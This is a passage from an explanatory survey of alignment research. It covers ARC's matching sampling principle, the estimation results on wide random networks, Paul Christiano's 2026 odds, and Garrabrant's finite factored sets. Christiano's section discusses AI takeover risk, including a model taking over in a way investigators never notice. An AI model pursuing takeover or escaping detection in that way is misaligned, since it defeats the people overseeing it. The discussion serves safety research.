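Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see this happen once. Someone who knows the structure can estimate the probability of each condition separately with about a million runs, or 3 million altogether, and multiply the results. This works only if the conditions are independent. If a single cause triggered all three, the true chance would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

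ARC's general conjecture is the *matching sampling principle*. It holds that for every kind of network there is a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, provided that someone gives it a suitable explanation of the particular network. Let *M* be the network and θ its weights. Its input has two parts, a context *c* and a remainder *x*, and the estimator *G* has to predict the average output over *x* for a given *c*. It also receives an explanation π, which can be at most about as long as θ, and a tolerance ε. The principle requires

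E_c[(*G*(θ, π, *c*, ε) − E_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x[*M*_θ(*c*, *x*)]],

where E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The left side is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the error that one would expect from averaging 1/ε² random samples. *G* may take only about as long as running the network 1/ε² times, so with ε = 0.01 it competes against 10,000 samples.

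In an earlier version, *G* had to predict a single number, and π could simply have contained that number. The context prevents this, because an explanation of limited length cannot list the answers for a vast number of contexts, so it has to describe something that helps with all of them.

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition yet, but one of ARC's examples makes it fairly clear. Suppose there are grounds to expect a network's average output to be 0, but it returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an estimated average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would count those 100 inputs as 1 and keep assuming 0 for all the others, because it has no reason to treat them alike. ARC believes that if the network really does always return 1, there is a short explanation of why, and the estimator would need that explanation before changing its estimate for the other inputs.

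The case for the principle is that good explanations make up for this apparent handicap. Take a circuit with 100 yes-or-no inputs whose average output is 0.49, when a naive argument gives 0.5. About 10,000 samples would reveal the gap. The circuit might ignore 90 of its inputs and, by chance, output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of the other ten. Once π specifies which inputs matter, the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

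An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so in a second version of the principle an algorithm builds π while the network is training, using about as much computing time as the training. Safe training would then take about twice the computing time of ordinary training, which ARC considers a small increase, though this is still only a conjecture. The explanation could also be as large as the network and just as unreadable. Most research on the inner workings of neural networks aims for a partial explanation that people can understand, while ARC wants a complete one that only an algorithm has to use.

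### Results on wide random networks

The first substantial result appeared in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and then applies a fixed function to each resulting number. In this case, the function replaced negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, as they are before training, and so were the inputs. The task was to predict the average output of one particular network over those inputs.

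Their method tracks the distribution of values through the network, one layer at a time, using numbers called *cumulants*. The first-order cumulants are the averages, the second-order ones measure how much the values vary and how they vary together, and higher orders measure departures from a bell curve. The input follows an exact bell curve, so its cumulants are known. At each layer, the algorithm computes how the weights change the cumulants and approximates the effect of the fixed function. After the last layer, it gives an estimate of the average output without having run the network on any input.

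The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ, where *n* is the number of units in each layer and *K* is the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks. With *K* = 3, doubling the width cuts the squared error to an eighth. For a fixed number of layers and a sufficiently small error ε, the best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², while sampling takes *n*²/ε² to reach the same accuracy. At large widths, the algorithm is faster by a factor of about *n*. The proof covers only networks whose activation function is a polynomial, but the experiments used ReLU, the standard function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

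In these experiments, with 256 units per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 on networks with four. With eight hidden layers, they began to do worse than sampling when *K* reached 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) acknowledges that the new algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

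The rare-event results matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues changed the last step to make the network output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was a small probability. They allowed their algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would take. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000, and it was more accurate than every alternative they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

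If this worked on trained models, developers could train a model to avoid a disaster that had never occurred in training. In a small experiment, Wu and colleagues used such estimates to train a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random one with 16. The small network learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. They suggest that the estimates get worse as training proceeds because the guarantees hold only for random weights.

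The main limit of the result is that it applies only to networks with random weights. Training makes the weights far from random, and a few high-order cumulants that the algorithm ignores may then become important. ARC compares its position to a proof by induction in which random networks are the base case and the missing step is a way to update the explanation after each small change in training. It expects this step to be much harder. There is partial progress on networks with a single very wide hidden layer in which only the last set of weights is trained.

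ARC also invited outsiders to improve the algorithms, in a contest with AIcrowd, a company that runs machine-learning competitions. The warm-up round opened on 28 May 2026 and used networks with eight hidden layers. Many entries seem to have been written with help from language models, and the best ones fed ARC's own cumulant estimates into small trained networks. ARC then raised the depth to 32 layers, where its methods were weak, to encourage new ideas. The last phase used 16 layers of 1,024 units and closed on 17 October, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

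One participant would have preferred trained networks and asked what ARC based its bet on. The reply cited examples where the matching sampling principle appears to hold, the lack of convincing counterexamples, and philosophical reasoning. This is modest support for such a sweeping conjecture, which implies, for instance, that one could predict how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

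### Christiano's return and the odds in 2026

ARC also housed a team, ARC Evals, that tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude for dangerous abilities. The team became a separate nonprofit, METR. Christiano served on METR's board for a time, and METR now lists him as a former adviser. He went on from ARC to work for the US government as technical lead at the AI Safety Institute and its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to his home page.

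In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, while still working one day a week at the government centre. In September he joined the board and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The foundation says that in his government role he will stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

He explained his return in *Returning to ARC* (2026). He guessed there was a 20–30% chance that existing methods would break down before AI became broadly superhuman, meaning that nobody could get competitive work out of such systems without them taking over. He regarded ARC's plan as the most promising single backup. The plan is to explain why a model behaves well in training, use the explanation to predict how it will behave elsewhere, and train it on those predictions.

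ARC's approach rests on two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, even if the explanation is very long. Christiano thinks this is very likely, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always managed to explain surprising results eventually. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. Training finds a network's abilities by making many small adjustments to its weights, and ARC hopes to find explanations in the same way. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard.

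A commenter raised the more basic objection that whether an action is aligned depends on many things outside the model, such as what someone wanted, whether they were mistaken and who else is affected. A complete account of the model's computation would not settle which parts count as serving a person's purpose, just as a complete record of an employee's movements would not show whether the employee had done what their manager meant.

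Christiano's replies to another reader partly answer this objection. ARC's estimator would never output the statement that a model "is trying to take over", but it could estimate how likely an investigation of some incident would be to find something horribly wrong, and that estimate should jump when a takeover attempt begins. People would still judge what is wrong, and the estimator would only have to predict their judgement. Christiano admitted that this fails if the model takes over in a way that investigators would never notice. The estimator would then be predicting what people would find instead of what had happened, which is the human simulator's mistake in the diamond case. He thinks that good estimates of this kind would solve most of the problem, and that the rest will require philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of what people observe.

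He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. The even odds he gave in 2021 were for a different question, whether a good algorithm could be found at all, with no deadline. Including smaller benefits, he estimated that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thought that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

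## From May 2021: Scott Garrabrant's finite factored sets

A table of probabilities shows which facts tend to occur together, but not which came first. Garrabrant wanted to know how much of the order someone could work out from such a table alone. The best existing answer was Judea Pearl's theory of causal graphs. In *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant called it the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein.

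Pearl, a computer scientist, draws each variable as a point, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. A rule called d-separation gives the independences that a graph implies. Pearl's method works backwards from the independences in the data to the graphs that could have produced them. Suppose rain and a sprinkler on a random timer are independent, but both are correlated with wet grass. Wet grass can't cause either, because rain and the sprinkler would then be correlated.

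This method cannot determine the order of two variables when it has data on only those two. If *X* and *Y* are dependent, then *X* may cause *Y*, *Y* may cause *X*, or something else may cause both, and each of these graphs can produce any table of probabilities. If they are independent, neither causes the other, which also leaves their order undetermined.

Garrabrant objected to an earlier step, the choice of variables. A study of smoking that measured tar and cancer would produce a different graph from one that measured "how much bad stuff is in your body" and the ratio of tar to cancer. He proposed starting from a bare set of possible outcomes and treating every variable that could be defined on it equally. With two bits, for example, whether they differ is as much a variable as the value of either bit.

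### From partitions to time

A *partition* splits a set into parts so that each element is in exactly one part. It works like a question about the elements, with one part for each answer. In his newsletter summary of the theory, Rohin Shah used the example of a menu of chai, Sprite, lava cake, strawberry sorbet, lasagna and Caesar salad. "Drink, dessert or savoury?" splits the menu into three pairs, and "Hot or cold?" splits it into two groups of three.

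A *factorization* is a set of partitions, called factors, each with at least two parts, such that choosing one part from each factor picks out exactly one element. Shah's two questions form a factorization, since the only hot drink is chai, the only cold dessert is sorbet, and so on. "Hot or cold?" and "What is the first letter?" do not, because lasagna and lava cake are both hot and both begin with L. A factorization is like a coordinate system in which each element has its own coordinates and every combination of coordinates corresponds to an element.

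The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations. The numbers of parts in the factors must multiply to 4, which leaves one factor with four parts or two factors with two parts each. The first option gives one factorization, with each number in a part of its own. For the second, there are three ways to cut the set into equal halves:

- low and high: {0, 1} and {2, 3}
- even and odd: {0, 2} and {1, 3}
- outer and inner: {0, 3} and {1, 2}

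Any two of these cuts form a factorization, which gives three more factorizations. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations and a set of eight has 1,681, while a set with a prime number of elements has only one. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not contain the sequence of these counts, and he added it on 30 April 2021.

A *finite factored set* is a finite set *S* with a factorization *B*. The *history* of a variable *X*, written *h*(*X*), is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. For example, *S* could be the eight strings of three bits, with one factor for each bit, and *X* could be whether the string, read as a binary number, is at least 2. The first two bits together always determine *X*, but neither bit always does so alone, so *h*(*X*) consists of the factors for those two bits.

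A smallest set exists because, if two sets of factors *H* and *K* each fix *X*, the factors they share also fix it. Suppose that elements *s* and *t* agree on the shared factors. Because every combination of answers occurs, there is an element *r* that matches *s* on *H* and *t* on every other factor. Then *r* matches *t* on all of *K*, so *r* has the same value of *X* as both *s* and *t*.

Two variables are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common. *X* comes *before* *Y* if *h*(*X*) is a strict subset of *h*(*Y*). In the three-bit example, the third bit is orthogonal to the question "at least 2?", and the first bit comes before that question.

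Garrabrant compared a history to an event's past light cone in physics, which contains everything that could have influenced the event. He used the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die at each step depending on their own state and their eight neighbours' states. If each starting cell is a factor, the history of a cell after one step is a block of nine starting cells, and after two steps it is a block of 25. A cell comes before a later one if its block lies inside the later cell's block.

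### The fundamental theorem

Two Game of Life cells with overlapping blocks are not orthogonal, but they become orthogonal once we know the states of the starting cells they share. Defining this *conditional orthogonality* takes some care. Suppose that you and I each toss a coin and someone reveals that the results match. My result can now be determined from either coin alone. The sets {my coin} and {your coin} have no element in common, so there is no smallest set that determines my result.

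Garrabrant therefore added a second requirement. Let *E* be the set of outcomes that remain possible. The conditional history of *X* given *E* is the smallest set of factors *H* that meets two conditions:

1. Within *E*, the factors in *H* fix the value of *X*.
2. Taking the values of the factors in *H* from one element of *E*, and all other values from another, always gives an element of *E*.

My coin alone fails the second condition, since combining my heads with your tails gives a pair that doesn't match. The conditional history of my result therefore consists of both coins. *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* if, for every value of *Z*, their conditional histories share no factor.

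The fundamental theorem connects this definition to probability. It considers distributions that are products over the factors, in which the probability of an element is the product of the probabilities of its parts. *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* exactly when

*P*(*x*, *z*) · *P*(*y*, *z*) = *P*(*x*, *y*, *z*) · *P*(*z*)

for all values *x*, *y* and *z* in every such distribution, which means that *X* and *Y* are always independent given *Z*. Garrabrant's proof, about eight pages long, turns events into polynomials and uses the fact that polynomials, like whole numbers, factor in only one way.

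The theorem makes it possible to infer hidden structure from data. Two dependent variables cannot be orthogonal, while two independent variables are either orthogonal or have probabilities that happen to balance exactly. Temporal inference assumes that such coincidences do not occur, and Pearl's method requires a similar assumption.

### Which bit came first?

Suppose that two bits have the following probabilities. *X* is the first bit, *Y* is the second, and *Z* is whether they differ.

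| *X* | *Y* | *Z* | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | same | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | differ | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | differ | 0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | same | 0.09 |

*X* is 0 with probability 0.1, and the bits are the same with probability 0.1. Both happen with probability 0.01, which is 0.1 × 0.1, and the probabilities of the other three combinations are also the products of their individual probabilities, so *X* and *Z* are independent. *X* and *Y* are not independent, because *Y* is 0 with probability 0.82. If they were, both bits would be 0 with probability 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.082, but the actual probability is 0.01.

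Garrabrant allows any *model* of the four outcomes, meaning a factored set with a function from its elements to the outcomes. Several elements can map to the same outcome, and he does not assume that the outcomes themselves have a factorization. In Shah's example, rain makes a pavement wet. The model has three independent factors: whether it rains, whether the pavement would get wet with rain, and whether it would get wet without rain. Garrabrant accepts an inference about time only if it holds in every model that fits the known facts.

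Here it does, by the following argument:

1. *X* and *Z* are orthogonal, so *h*(*X*) and *h*(*Z*) share no factor.
2. *Y* and *Z* together determine *X*, so every factor in *h*(*X*) is in *h*(*Y*) or *h*(*Z*). Step 1 rules out *h*(*Z*), so *h*(*X*) lies inside *h*(*Y*).
3. *X* and *Y* together determine *Z*, so by the same reasoning *h*(*Z*) lies inside *h*(*Y*).
4. *Z* varies, so *h*(*Z*) is not empty. *h*(*Y*) therefore contains at least one factor that *h*(*X*) lacks, and *X* comes before *Y*.

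In the simplest model, chance picks *X* and *Z* separately, and *Y* follows from them.

The assumption about coincidences is essential. Suppose instead that *Y* is determined first, and *X* is then 0 with probability 1/82 if *Y* is 0 and 1/2 if *Y* is 1. This gives the same table with the order reversed, but *X* and *Z* are independent only because of these particular probabilities. If 1/82 became 1/41, the probability that *X* is 0 and the bits are the same would be 0.02, whereas independence would require 0.0121.

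The commenter cousin_it pointed out that some balances are common. Let *X* be whether a person is taller than the median and *Y* whether they are older than the median. Each has probability 1/2, so each is independent of whether the two answers differ, however height and age are related. The argument would put each variable before the other, so no model fits. Garrabrant replied that the theory is not meant for probabilities of exactly 1/2, though adding symmetries might help.

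cousin_it also noted that owning a car on Monday precedes owning one on Tuesday without producing the required independence. Garrabrant agreed that the inference works in one direction only: the independence implies an order, but an order does not imply the independence. Another reader observed that causal inference from two variables already existed for real-valued data. If the errors left over from predicting *Y* from *X* are independent of *X*, then *Y* probably comes later. The two-bit result is therefore less unusual than the comparison with Pearl suggests.

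*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021), the full paper that followed in September, extends the example with a third bit, *W*. *W* depends on *X* and on *Z*, but given *Y*, it is independent of each. *Y* does not fully determine *W*, which could be a garbled copy of *Y*. From these facts, one can infer that *X* comes before *Y* and *Y* before *W*.

He also hoped to learn which concepts are basic. A symbol might be 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. Following the philosopher Nelson Goodman, we can call it "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" otherwise. Given the number, colour and grueness can each be defined from the other. But colour is independent of the number and grueness generally is not, so colour comes before grueness.

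### Does "before" mean earlier?

cousin_it doubted that the theory was about causes. Suppose that Bob opens ten envelopes and tells Alice what three of them contain. Alice's knowledge depends on fewer envelopes, so it comes "before" Bob's, although she got it from him. Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was partly why he spoke of time rather than causality. In his theory a variable is nothing more than the information it carries. Pearl can put a variable before *Y* and leave an exact copy of it off the path to *Y*, but for Garrabrant the two have the same history and so the same place in time.

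Christiano also thought "causal" was not quite right, but he defended the idea. If Alice might mishear, her knowledge depends on something besides the envelopes and no longer comes before Bob's. The puzzle arises only if her perception is perfect in every possible world.

When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from "*X* is before *Y*", Garrabrant wrote, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." One of his suggestions, that anything useless for learning about *Y* is also useless for learning about *X*, is precise but much weaker than saying that *X* happened first.

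cousin_it then asked what makes the starting state special. In a reversible system, the final state determines everything just as well, so it could equally supply the factors. Garrabrant replied that the probabilities can tell them apart. If the starting cells are independent, with probabilities that do not balance, later cells will generally not be. cousin_it objected that a physical system left alone for long enough becomes a soup in which nothing seems correlated with anything else. Garrabrant answered that such variables are only approximately independent. With a limited sample, though, an observer may be unable to tell the difference.

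Other comments were about the presentation. Christiano noted that a causal graph can already be written as independent sources of noise plus rules that compute each variable from its causes and its own noise. Garrabrant's theory keeps the noise and allows any rules, so Christiano thought the emphasis on sets instead of variables was a red herring. Koen Holtman thought the name usefully drew attention to how one splits the world into variables, since different splits can give very different graphs. But he questioned whether the name should stress that step when Garrabrant had also put so much work into replacing the graphs' arrows. Garrabrant admitted to Christiano that his surprise about the missing integer sequence had influenced the presentation, but thought graphs seem natural only to people who start from Pearl.

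### Agents, infinity and the cost of inference

Garrabrant was most interested in using factored sets to describe embedded agents. He hoped to resolve loops like the one in the chess example, where a prediction of a decision's effects influences the decision. He suggested that the prediction is a less detailed, or coarser, version of the effects. A coarse variable can have a smaller history than a detailed one, so the prediction could come before the decision and the decision before the effects, with no loop.

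He also defined what it means for an agent to observe an event. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to whether the event happens, and it must also be orthogonal to everything the agent cares about, given that the event does not happen. Someone deciding whether to open an umbrella if it rains meets both conditions, because the decision does not affect the weather and has no effect on a dry day. Shah noted that, beyond a few examples of inference, the work on agents and on learning which variables to use had still to be done.

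The proofs also require finite sets. Given infinitely many independent coins, the questions "Do all land heads?" and "Do all land tails?" both depend on every coin, so they should not be orthogonal. But in every product distribution, at least one of the two events has probability zero, so they are independent. Garrabrant conjectured that the fundamental theorem holds for infinite sets with finitely many factors, but expected it to fail for infinite sets in general.

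Inference may take a great deal of computation even for small sets. Five yes-or-no variables give 32 outcomes, which have about 10²⁶ partitions. There are also infinitely many models to consider, and in 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether any program could always decide if one variable must come before another. Such a program would be possible if one could compute a limit on the size of the models to check. He could show that a limit exists, but not how to calculate it.

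### Factored space models

Matthias Mayer later rebuilt the theory on independent background variables instead of partitions and found a more elegant proof of the theorem. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024), which Mayer co-wrote, presents this version. It calls orthogonality "structural independence" and strengthens the theorem by showing that two variables are structurally independent if they are independent throughout even a small region of product distributions. Some small change in the probabilities will therefore break any independence that is only coincidental.

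They also give an example of independences that a factored space model can represent exactly but no causal graph can. The temperature of a gas is a function of the energies of its particles, and a thermometer measures it with some random error. Once one knows the temperature, the energies give no further information about the reading, and once one knows the energies, the temperature gives none either. The rules of d-separation would then require the reading to be independent of the temperature and the energies together, which is false.

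Every causal graph converts into a factored space model. For each variable, the model has one factor per combination of values of its direct causes. A chain of three yes-or-no variables needs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 factors, so it takes 32 elements to represent eight outcomes. In this model, structural independence matches d-separation, and one variable comes before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

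Garrabrant and colleagues also prove what Garrabrant had suggested to cousin_it, that *X* comes before *Y*, or has the same history as *Y*, exactly when everything structurally independent of *Y* is also structurally independent of *X*. They think this justifies the word "time" but leave the philosophical argument for elsewhere. They acknowledge an earlier method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens, which uses independence between functions of variables but handles only two binary variables.

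Their own theorems still assume a finite set and describe what follows from a model, rather than how to find one in data. Mayer continued this work in *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024), which cites Shizuo Kakutani's 1948 paper on infinite products of probability distributions. An extension beyond finite sets would need this kind of mathematics.
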